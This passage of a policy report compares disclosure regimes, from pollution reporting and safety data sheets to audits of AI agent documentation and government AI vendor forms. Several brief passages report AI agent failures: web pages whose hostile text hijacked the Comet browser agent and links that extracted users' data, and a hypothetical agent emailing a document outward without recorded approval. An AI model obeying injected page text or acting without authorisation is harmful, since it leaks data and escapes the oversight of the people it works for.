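About 30% of the numbers should therefore begin with a 1, and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who make up numbers usually don't reproduce this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton found that the reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, didn't fit this pattern, which suggested that some plants weren't reporting those emissions accurately.

Neither test can prove that a particular plant misreported. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, and honest estimates may have unusual first digits if many plants use the same formula. But the two tests have different weaknesses, so together they are a good reason not to treat the TRI as a set of measurements. Random audits and automatic monitors would give stronger evidence.

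Honest companies can also report misleading figures if the official estimation method is poor. Oil and gas companies report methane under a separate federal programme for greenhouse gases, and the Biden administration revised the method they must use. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, reports that one industry consultant expected the revision to raise some companies' figures by four to ten times, while another predicted an increase of roughly 16%. On either forecast, a change of method alone could raise the published figure. The gas producer EQT has cited the revised rule as one reason its reported methane emissions rose in 2025.

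### Drinking water, greenhouse gases and fracking

Later studies of other disclosure rules give stronger evidence of cause and effect, mostly because those rules affected some organizations more than others or took effect at different times.

In 1996 Congress required US water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities had to mail the report to their customers, while smaller ones could publicize it in cheaper ways. Among the larger utilities, the rule reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

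These are large effects, and lost sales can't easily explain them, because households usually can't switch water suppliers. Managers may have worried about angry calls, the local newspaper or the town council. Since utilities generally arrange their own water tests, some of the improvement could reflect more careful timing of samples, but that seems unlikely to account for all of it. The result also suggests that how information is delivered matters, since a letter reaches people who would never have searched a database.

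The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, the federal programme that covers methane, has collected emissions data from large industrial sites since 2010. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that sites reduced their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. Tomar attributes this mainly to benchmarking, in which managers use other sites' reports to judge their own performance. A manager who knows only that her cement plant emitted 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide can't tell whether that is good. If she learns that a similar plant emitted 700,000 tonnes to make the same amount of cement, she has a target and some evidence that she can reach it.

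This mechanism can work without public readers, since the companies that supplied the data may be its most attentive users. It suits greenhouse gases better than toxic chemicals because it needs a common measure, and accepted factors convert each greenhouse gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Companies also have less room to skew their estimates of emissions from burning fuel, which follow fairly closely from how much fuel they bought.

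Fracking provides a test that doesn't rely on companies' own figures. Operators pump water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to release oil or gas, and the salty wastewater can pollute rivers. Many US states began at different times to require operators to disclose their wells and the chemicals they used. In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023) found that concentrations of salts that are a sign of fracking pollution fell by 9% to 14% in rivers and streams after the rules took effect.

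Most of the improvement came from cleaner operations, with fewer spills and fewer hazardous chemicals, rather than from less drilling. Bonetti and colleagues conclude that disclosure worked by increasing public pressure and helping campaigners to organize. States that required disclosure might also have tightened other rules at about the same time, which is hard to rule out completely. But the evidence comes from water samples, so changes made only in companies' reports can't explain the improvement, though they might explain part of the fall in releases reported to the TRI.

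### The dispute over greenhouse gas reporting

The greenhouse gas programme may not survive. In September 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 categories of emitters, such as power plants and refineries. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, points out that this would leave only one category, oil and gas. Under the plan, gas distributors would not report data for any year after 2024, and the rest of the oil and gas industry would not have to report until 2034 (EPA, 2025).

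The agency hasn't carried out the plan so far. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 emissions from March 31 to October 30, 2026, and changed nothing else. *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that EPA said it would finish the repeal by then, and that about 8,200 emitters are affected. The October deadline has passed, and as of early December EPA does not seem to have issued a final rule.

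Many companies that have to report don't want the programme to end. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* describes numerous industry comments in favour of keeping at least part of it. This may be partly because companies would otherwise face different rules in each state that runs its own programme.

Santarsiero gives a less flattering account of the oil and gas industry on DeSmog, a website critical of the industry, using government records that the National Security Archive obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Santarsiero, oil and gas companies publicly urged EPA to keep the programme while the industry privately pressed the agency to weaken the revised methane rule. At a private trade meeting in 2023, an energy analyst called that rule a "major PR headache" and asked how companies would explain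 the higher figures to their investors. Though only one person's remark, this is unusually direct evidence that companies worry about who will see a published number, and it suggests that they may respond by trying to change how EPA calculates it.

The Environmental Integrity Project released the 2024 greenhouse gas data itself, but it can't make companies report new figures. It notes that few states have mandatory programmes that could fill the gap.

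### What this pressure could do for AI agents

Benchmarking could put pressure on agent developers too. If every developer had to publish its agent's rate of wrong payments on the same test, the engineers who built the worst-scoring agent would learn that a competitor had solved a problem they hadn't.

But the developers would work to improve whatever number the rule specified. Suppose it required disclosure of the number of wrong payments a year, and an agent made 100 of them, averaging $50 each. An update that cut this to 20 wrong payments averaging $2,000 would improve the published figure by 80%, while customers' losses rose from $5,000 to $40,000.

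## What audits of published AI agent documents find

A law requiring agent developers to publish safety information would add little if they already published most of what deployers need. Document audits are the most direct evidence of what developers publish. Researchers search each developer's public documents for a fixed list of facts and record which ones they find. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the main audit of agents, and two other audits examine the models that agents run on.

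### How a document audit works

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 products and kept 30 that were publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and able to carry out general tasks with limited supervision. For each agent they filled in 45 fields, such as which actions need a user's approval and how a user can stop the agent. They used only information that was public on December 31, 2025, and ran no tests of their own.

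They wrote "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist, and "None found" when they couldn't find any public information. If an agent has "None found" under third-party testing, its developer may have paid for a test and kept the results private.

Each of the seven researchers filled in particular fields for every agent, so one person judged all the stop controls, for example, by the same standard. A second person then reviewed each entry. The researchers had to resolve discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or less than 3%. But a reviewer who has seen the first answer may be inclined to accept it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a stricter method in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies that build large AI models. Two people scored each item independently, and they disagreed on 10.6% of the items.

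Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the record, but received substantive comments for only four of the 30 agents. Their audit probably contains some mistakes that more responsive developers would have caught. In Wan and colleagues' audit, the average score rose by 9.7 points out of 100 after companies responded to their initial scores. Some companies may have published new facts at that stage, but others pointed to information that the researchers had missed or misread.

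### Safety fields are mostly blank

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of the 240 safety fields, which include guardrails, test results and known incidents, 135 (56%) were blank, compared with about 8% of the other fields.

Enterprise agents, which automate work inside a company, had the highest share of blank safety fields at 66%, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat assistants. In the AI Agent Index's *Glean Agents* entry, for example, the researchers wrote "None found" for sandboxing (confining an agent to a closed environment), the types of risk evaluated, internal safety results and third-party testing.

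Enterprise agents also often run with little supervision. An employee sets one up step by step, but afterwards it may start work whenever an email arrives, with nobody watching. The finance manager would find the least safety information about the kind of product she is buying, and her staff might not catch its mistakes.

The biggest gap is in test results. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers published capability benchmark scores for nine agents, often without matching safety results. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Anthropic's coding agent Claude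 Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, the same four that have agent-specific system cards.

Even the figure of four depends on judgement. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues count only two dedicated cards, ChatGPT Agent's and Gemini's. Claude Code's entry cites the system card for Opus 4.5, one of the models Claude Code runs on. That card has a section on the misuse of agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but four of those fields refer to the Opus card, and two of the four cite the same section.

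A completed field can also contain very little information, since the average entry is 14 words long. An entry may help a deployer find a document without indicating whether the test described there went well.

Developers document controls better than test results. Staufer and colleagues found instructions for pausing or stopping 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx or n8n, all of which can act autonomously. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company that spotted one suspicious payment might then have to halt all its automated work.

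Records of what an agent did are less consistent. Ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions, and six show only a summary of their reasoning. For many enterprise agents, public documents don't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

These figures may not describe the finance manager's three candidates. Staufer and colleagues excluded agents built for a single field, so an agent that only processes invoices wouldn't qualify. They also favoured prominent products, and smaller vendors may well publish less.

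### Three agents, three divisions of responsibility

Staufer and colleagues studied three agents more closely. The differences between them help explain why one form of documentation may not suit every agent.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Carries out tasks on websites from a chat window | Browses and acts on websites for the user | Automates work in a company's customer records |
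| Who shapes its behaviour | OpenAI, which makes both the model and the scaffold | Perplexity, together with the websites it visits | OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer |
| Approval by a person | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | Not required once a task has started | Required by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it |
| Published safety tests of the agent | A system card | None found | An outside security test, without results |

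OpenAI can test the model and scaffold of ChatGPT Agent together. Its system card covers serious risks, including attempts to bypass the agent's safeguards, false statements, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. But a finance manager can't use a good result on biological weapons to judge how often the agent would pay a forged invoice. The deployer also has to manage a risk from the product's design. Staff use the same chat window to ask questions and to start real transactions, so they may not expect a request to have consequences outside the chat.

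Much of the risk with Comet comes from outsiders. In 2025 security researchers showed that hostile text on a web page could act as a command to the browser, and that a specially made link could extract data from connected services. Perplexity has published research on defences against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results for Comet itself. Amazon has also threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. A company whose employees use Comet could be drawn into a dispute between Perplexity and a website that has no contract with either company.

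HubSpot's Breeze leaves the most to the deployer, although it works mostly with a company's own records, which limits the damage it can do elsewhere. The *Breeze Agents* page lists three security frameworks, but HubSpot can't publish a failure rate for an agent that doesn't exist until a customer configures it. HubSpot could publish results for a typical configuration and list the settings that would change them.

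### Ninety-seven names for one kind of information

Even published facts can be hard to find. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of these names, about evaluation under 52, about training under 38 and about licences under eight. Companies' annual reports, by contrast, put lawsuits under the same heading, so an analyst comparing two companies knows where to look.

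Mamirov and colleagues grouped the section names with software that matches similar wording, so the counts are approximate. Some of the variation is probably trivial, such as "Usage" in one card and "How to use" in another. The content also varies. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often without detail.

They then built an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models. For each topic, the system searched the web and passed what it found to three language models, which rated the topic as covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. The system used the majority rating. Safety tests and severe risks made up 45 of the 100 available points. Several leading developers scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%. The largest gap was on deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of a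 possible 200 points.

The exercise cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it every week. But Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scoring, so the accuracy of the scores is hard to judge. A majority vote can correct a random mistake by one model, but not a mistake that all three make. For example, if the search misses a document, all three will rate the information as absent. The description of the framework is also inconsistent, since the text refers to 23 subsections and the published list has 36.

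Wan and colleagues compared software with human researchers by having an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 4 look for the same information about six companies. On average, the agent found more than the humans on 13 of 100 items per company and less on eight. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts had to check its findings. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the result supports using software to find documents more than letting it judge them alone.

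The two audits also disagree about xAI, the developer of Grok. Mamirov and colleagues rank it among the best, but Wan and colleagues put it joint last, with 14 points out of 100. Both rankings may be right by their own criteria. Mamirov and colleagues give most weight to risks and safety tests, which xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 covers at length. Wan and colleagues scored the earlier Grok 3, and about a third of their points are for disclosing training data, computing power and other inputs. Neither ranking would help much in choosing an invoice agent. None of Mamirov and colleagues' 36 subsections covers an agent's tools, permissions, approval steps or logs.

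### Why the transparency index fell

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies that build foundation models, the large models that other products are built on. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025.

Much of that fall comes from a change in the companies scored. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only five or six points, to about 49. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. Among the returning companies, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16.

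The researchers also changed the test, keeping only nine of the 100 indicators the same, adapting 36 from older ones and adding 55 new ones. They made several indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for vaguely describing its model's capabilities, but now it must list the ones it specifically trained for.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also dropped, from 74% to 30%. One that refused told the researchers that this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies focused on business customers. In 2024, every company in the index wrote its own report, but in 2025 only seven of the 13 did, and Wan and colleagues wrote the other six from public sources. Those six scored about half as much on average as the other seven. Companies that agree to write a report are probably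 more open anyway, but writing one also lets them reveal facts that outsiders couldn't find.

The unchanged indicators are better evidence that some companies actually became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. Amazon's change matters more to deployers. In 2024 it committed to notifying customers of new versions of its Titan models and giving them time to switch. In 2025 it acknowledged that it doesn't publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models, although it labels each model with its life-cycle stage. Five other companies also disclosed no such protocol. These companies' customers may struggle to tell which version of a model a test result describes.

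Companies scored highest on the "downstream" indicators, which cover how others use a model, but still met only about half of them. They were most open about the rules they set for customers. All 13 companies published terms of use and a list of prohibited uses, documents that can also help a company defend itself in court. They disclosed much less about what happens in practice, meeting 25% of the indicators on usage data and 29% of those on the model's impact. Twelve companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time.

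A company can score well without disclosing the fact being scored, because Wan and colleagues also award a point if it explains that it doesn't have the information and names whoever does. Writer scored 100% on usage data and IBM 80%, probably in part because they explained that they lack such data from their business customers. Rewarding this admission is reasonable, but a reader who sees "100%" may expect actual usage figures.

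IBM's total of 95, the highest in the index's history, was for its model Granite 3.3. Its agent product, watsonx, is one of the four agents for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent. Similarly, the four model developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, far more than the others, but enterprise agents had the most blanks in their safety fields. A developer's score for its model could therefore easily mislead a buyer about how well its agent is documented.

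Official guidance may not close this gap soon. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that draft documentation guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers only datasets and models, leaving whole systems to future work.

Neither index seems to have published a 2026 edition by early December. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025 but isn't a new audit. All these figures are at least about a year old, and some developers have probably filled gaps or opened new ones since then.

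### What a completed field leaves open

A document audit can establish that a developer has made a claim, but not that the claim is true. Zhao gives the example of a firm that states that "a person approves every external email". Its agent then sends a document to a press address. The agent's log shows that somebody clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the separate system that issues permissions has no record of approving the email. A researcher who had read only the firm's documentation would have filled in the approval field without finding this discrepancy.

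Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the exact policy and version, the actions and dates it covers, which records would settle the matter and who writes them. The rule for deciding whether the claim holds must also be fixed in advance. The statement that Breeze requires approval "by default" meets few of these conditions. It describes a setting, which can show what an agent is able to do but not what it has done.

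The audits also didn't measure whether anyone reads the documents. Researchers have published download counts for companies' annual reports, but nobody seems to have done so for system cards or trust-centre pages. If all 30 agents had excellent cards, the audit results would improve a lot, but buyers might still make the same choices.

Serious customers may also receive more information than the public. A vendor might show its security test results only to companies that sign a confidentiality agreement, and Staufer and colleagues would still have to write "None found". There is some indirect evidence that developers know much more than they publish. When the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* first asked companies to submit reports, in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators.

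A vendor's private disclosures probably depend on who is asking. A large bank may get the full security report and a call with the engineers, while a 300-person company gets a link to the trust-centre page. The bank usually can't share what it learns, so the smaller company doesn't benefit from the bank's bargaining power.

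## What buyers and vendors say about disclosure forms

Small buyers may learn more from vendors if they ask together. In 2023, staff at the city of San José, California, asked companies how their AI products handled privacy and data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Other governments had the same problem. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, about 50 agencies met that November, and in March 2024 the new coalition published a standard form for vendors, the AI FactSheet. By August 2025 the coalition had more than 850 member agencies.

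Researchers have since read completed copies of the form and interviewed people who write and receive them. Reading the forms can show that a failure rate is missing, and interviews can give some idea why.

### Twenty-three open questions

Vendors answer the 23 questions in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* in their own words. Topics include the system's purpose, training data, performance, biases, weaknesses and updates. Vendors must state which performance metrics they use and the system's current results. But the coalition didn't specify a test, a dataset or a unit, so one vendor can report accuracy while another reports hours saved.

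The coalition wrote the form for AI systems in general, so the form leaves out much of what a buyer of an agent needs. No question covers which actions the agent can take without approval or how staff can stop it. The closest question is whether a person can overwrite the system's outputs, but overwriting an output is little help after the agent has sent a payment.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). They also scored 39 completed forms, some not public, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. An answer got one point if it contained little or no relevant information, two if it was partly informative and three if specific. Two researchers scored each answer separately and then settled their disagreements.

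### What vendors wrote

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score and 10 got the middle score. One vendor disclosed little beyond having collected its data "with proprietary methods".

Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric. None of the 39 got the top score for performance, which required a vendor to report its method and results, who ran the test, and when it would test again.

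Even the forms with numbers were hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and another reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%. A buyer can't tell which product is better, because no vendor used a public dataset and the two tests may have little in common. A hurried buyer might also hold it against the second vendor that it disclosed missing its own target.

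The rubric wasn't designed for a form with many questions, so the researchers had to decide which answers counted towards which score. The finding that more than half the forms had no performance figures depends much less on such judgements.

For a company choosing an invoice agent, those missing figures matter more than the missing description of the training data. An error rate would help a finance manager choose an agent, but she could do little with a description of the data. City officials, however, have good reasons to ask about training data, since it can make a system biased against some residents.

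### Three purposes that conflict

Kuehnert and colleagues found three purposes that people wanted the form to serve. Many vendors treated it as marketing, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Agencies and most vendors wanted it to help buyers judge whether a product was good enough. Both sides hoped it would start a longer relationship in which they could discuss the product more openly.

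Suppose a developer knows that its invoice agent pays the wrong supplier once in 2,000 invoices. The developer would leave this error rate out of an advertisement, because a competitor that publishes nothing might look safer. In an assessment, the rate is probably the most useful number the developer could give, along with a description of the test. In a private conversation, the developer might add that most of the errors involve handwritten invoices and suggest that a person approve those. If one public text has to serve all three purposes, the developer will be tempted to write something like "high accuracy".

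Assessing vendors also conflicts with building relationships with them. A privacy specialist at one city recalled that a vendor had answered honestly, though imperfectly, because it trusted that the questions weren't a "gotcha". But a buyer choosing among three products has to count bad answers against a vendor. Vendors who expect this have reason to be less frank.

The unravelling argument assumes that buyers will treat a missing figure as a bad sign. They could, but when more than half of vendors leave the figure out, a buyer who rejected all of those vendors would have far fewer products to choose from.

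Not all buyers want technical answers. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that how the AI worked didn't matter, only how it solved the problem. Some vendors write for such readers. When asked about performance, one said its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That is relevant to a purchase, but it doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

### Why vendors hold back

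Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they send to a government may become public under freedom-of-information laws and reach their competitors. Several regarded their prompts and methods as their main advantage. Many also build on other companies' models, so they don't know what data those models were trained on. Some suggested letting vendors tick the name of a common model on the form.

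Reliance on other companies' models could explain many of the gaps in disclosure about training data, but not the gaps about performance. A developer that builds its invoice agent on another company's model can still run 1,000 invoices through it and count the mistakes. Publishing the count wouldn't reveal the developer's prompts, though it might lose the developer sales if a competitor quoted the figure to customers. Other vendors may have no figure because they never tested their agents, and the study doesn't establish how common that is.

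All nine vendor interviewees worked for organizations with 200 people or fewer. Large developers have more lawyers, and some train their own models, so their reasons for withholding information may differ.

### Buyers who can't interpret the answers

Better answers would help only if buyers could interpret them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities. One privacy specialist's department asked vendors for statistics such as R-squared, a measure of how well a model's predictions fit the data, but the staff didn't know what value would be good enough. The specialist and others wanted clear thresholds, which existing guidance deliberately leaves to each city. Interviewees also wanted an independent body to vet products for them.

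Some buyers don't know what to ask. Staff at one city bought a chatbot without considering that it might give false answers, and they never discussed it with the vendor. Another city wanted to check that its gunshot detection system still worked, but the vendor gave it neither results nor advice on testing, so staff had to invent their own metrics.

Only three of the 19 interviewees came from cities with fewer than 200,000 people, and employees of smaller cities were less likely to know where to get help. The study may therefore understate the difficulties that a typical local government faces.

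Large buyers struggle too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined 13 federal AI purchases. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Department of Defense, had trouble getting access to technical experts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials on one project struggled to set criteria for comparing bids. The 13 purchases aren't representative of all federal buying, but a 300-person company would probably struggle with the same tasks.

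According to Kuehnert and colleagues, agencies that lack usable results often fall back on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, although neither covers how often a product makes mistakes.

### AI that arrives without a form

Buyers also often acquire AI without sending anyone a form. Johnson and colleagues found that the seven cities acquired most of their AI without competitive bidding. Employees used free tools or bought cheap subscriptions with government purchasing cards, companies donated products, and cities joined contracts that other governments had negotiated. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) conclude in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* that most resources for responsible AI purchasing don't apply to most of the AI that governments acquire.

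The pattern extends beyond those cities. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025) draws on conversations with more than 50 practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. It reports that agencies often get AI through free pilots, grants and new features in software they already use. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of interviews in the UK and EU, describes the same routes.

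New features are the most relevant route for the invoice company. Its accounting software might gain an agent in a routine update, under a contract it signed years ago. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they had struggled to turn off AI features in software they depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but a company can't easily drop its accounting software. A disclosure rule that applied only to formal tenders would not cover these cases.

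### What companies want to know about their own agents

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* focuses on agents, while the FactSheet studies cover AI in general. Two researchers at Credo AI interviewed ten governance practitioners and experts, who asked for "agent cards". The researchers also drew on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. In the survey, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave the same rating to audit trails that trace an agent's logic and sources.

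Nearly all interviewees wanted to start with a list of the company's agents, showing who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is active. Some companies have thousands of agents, many of them built by employees who aren't programmers. For executives such as a chief information officer, an agent card would mainly show who is responsible for the agent and how risky it is overall.

Security staff and the people who build agents would use the card's finer details, such as the agent's tools and permissions, to assess the agent and limit the damage it could do. One worry is that an agent often inherits the permissions of whoever set it up. An interviewee in healthcare explained that an employee with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague, who could then see those records through the agent. Similarly, if a finance manager sets up an invoice agent under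 her own login, an assistant who can give it instructions might be able to make payments that he couldn't make before.

Interviewees also wanted a map of the connections between agents and a record of the steps and permissions behind each decision. A developer can supply only part of this information, such as the tools an agent comes with and the permissions it needs. Only the deployer knows who owns the agent and what access it actually has. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* proposes that governance software fill in much of the card automatically from the agent's settings and test results. This would help keep the card current, though Credo AI sells governance software and so has a commercial interest in the proposal.

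The study gives almost no detail on how the researchers chose their interviewees or survey respondents. It also measures what people say they need, and an executive can rate a safeguard as critical without giving anything up for it. As with shoppers and nutrition labels, what people say may differ from what they do. None of these studies ran a better test, which would be to give buyers different disclosures for the same agents and see whether they chose differently.

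### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues still see value in the FactSheet, which they think works best as the start of a conversation. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an agency can ask who does the reviews and what they check. They advise agencies to plan for such follow-up questions and to add independent audits, pilots or tests rather than base a technical evaluation on the form alone. The coalition has discussed a "stamp of approval" for vendors, and Kuehnert and colleagues advise it not to base any quality certification solely on the form.

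This advice fits their evidence, but it depends on the vendor answering. Johnson and colleagues heard about some helpful vendors, including one that was open about its drones' limits, which led a city to avoid using them where they were inaccurate. They heard many more stories about vendors who refused to complete a FactSheet, change a contract or supply basic information. One city found that its contract included only five support phone calls.

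A buyer's power also depends on its internal rules. When a vendor told one IT director that basic performance information was "proprietary", she cancelled the purchase because city policy required an AI review, which the vendor couldn't pass with that answer. In other cities, reviewers couldn't stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

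A small company can give its finance manager this power more easily than a city can change its purchasing rules. But if all three developers refuse to answer, she has to go without an agent.

Talking to each customer separately is also expensive for the developer. If it has 5,000 small customers and each wants a two-hour call with an engineer, the calls would take 10,000 hours, or about five engineers working full time for a year. The developer could write one good answer for all 5,000 in a tiny fraction of that time. A form that replaces these calls would therefore most help the buyers who are least able to hold them.

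Buyers could also put their questions into contracts, but this seems rare. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate and about 5% addressed transparency. Federal officials planning disaster relief joined an existing contract to save time, and then couldn't require the vendor to test improvements to the product (GAO, 2026).

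Working together has only partly helped buyers. The coalition has persuaded many vendors to complete its form, but it mainly checks whether answers are complete, not whether they are accurate or technically sound. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments also tell each other about their experiences with products. This is promising because a vendor can't easily withhold what its customers have seen for themselves, but it requires agencies to record those experiences. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined systematically collected such lessons. When Veterans Affairs dropped a suicide-prevention tool that wasn't worth its extra cost, the officials responsible didn't document what they had learned, although the department was buying other tools for the same purpose.

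Legal requirements might change what vendors write. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that mandatory forms with open questions would have many of the same weaknesses, and they suggest comparing them with a New York City law on hiring software that specifies how companies must measure bias. But their evidence comes from a voluntary form and from vendors who chose to take part in the coalition. Vendors outside the coalition may disclose less, and those inside might disclose more if their answers were confidential. We therefore can't predict from this study how vendors would respond to a law that specified the test and penalized them for leaving out the result.

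## Rules that already require documentation for professional users

Some laws already require a supplier to document its product for the businesses that use it. Chemical companies have had this duty for decades, and sellers of US hospital software have had it for predictive tools since the end of 2024. Both kinds of documentation serve readers with professional responsibilities, so they resemble agent documentation more than food labels do.

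### Safety data sheets

A safety data sheet describes a hazardous chemical for the businesses that handle it. Suppose a furniture workshop with 20 employees buys a drum of paint stripper. The owner isn't a chemist, but she has to choose gloves, decide where to store the drum and know what to do if paint stripper gets in someone's eyes. She is responsible for her workers' safety but depends on the supplier for the facts, and a finance manager who uses an invoice agent is in much the same position.

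The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals since the 1980s. Its original rule listed the facts a sheet had to contain but let suppliers choose the layout. In 2012 OSHA adopted a United Nations format with 16 sections in a fixed order, and suppliers had until June 2015 to switch. The European Union uses the same 16 headings. First aid is always in section 4, firefighting in section 5 and protective equipment in section 8.

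A fixed order is especially useful when a document has several kinds of reader. A firefighter, a doctor and the workshop owner need different facts, and each can go straight to the right section. The city officials' FactSheet also has standard questions, but its answers have to serve as both marketing and evidence.

OSHA's rule also requires the supplier to send the safety data sheet with the first shipment, add significant new information about hazards within three months, and send the revised sheet with the next shipment. The buyer therefore gets the sheet even if she has never heard of it. But it arrives after she has bought the product, so it helps her use the product safely more than it helps her choose between products.

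The sheets have often been inaccurate, incomplete and hard to understand. In *Assessment of the Accuracy of Material Safety Data Sheets* (Kolp, Williams and Burtan, 1995), experts checked 150 sheets and found only 11% accurate in all four areas they examined: health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits. *Accuracy, Comprehensibility, and Use of Material Safety Data Sheets* (Nicol and colleagues, 2008) reviewed the wider research and found serious problems with accuracy and completeness. In three comprehension studies that OSHA has cited, literate workers understood only about 60% of the health and safety information on the sheets.

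Those studies came before the US switched to the fixed format, so they don't measure how well it works. Standard headings make information easier to find but don't ensure that it's accurate. Europe has used the 16 headings for many years, yet more recent inspections there suggest that although sheets have improved, about a third still break the rules.

Errors can also spread along the supply chain. A company that makes paint stripper from purchased solvents relies on its suppliers' safety data sheets to write its own. An agent developer that summarizes another company's model card similarly relies on that company's information, but it also has to describe risks that appear only when it combines the model with tools.

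### The 31 attributes in hospital software

The closest precedent for agent documentation comes from US hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Participation is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), nearly all non-federal general hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based physicians use certified software.

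In January 2024 ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which added a disclosure requirement for predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of these tools, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Developers didn't have to offer such tools, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

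That information consisted of 31 "source attributes", which many people called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in health care, lists many of them, including who built the tool and who funded it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

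Much of this list would suit an invoice agent with little change. The finance manager wants to know the agent's intended use, known risks, performance and update schedule. But the tools mostly advised clinicians, so the list doesn't address her questions about payment limits and stopping a task.

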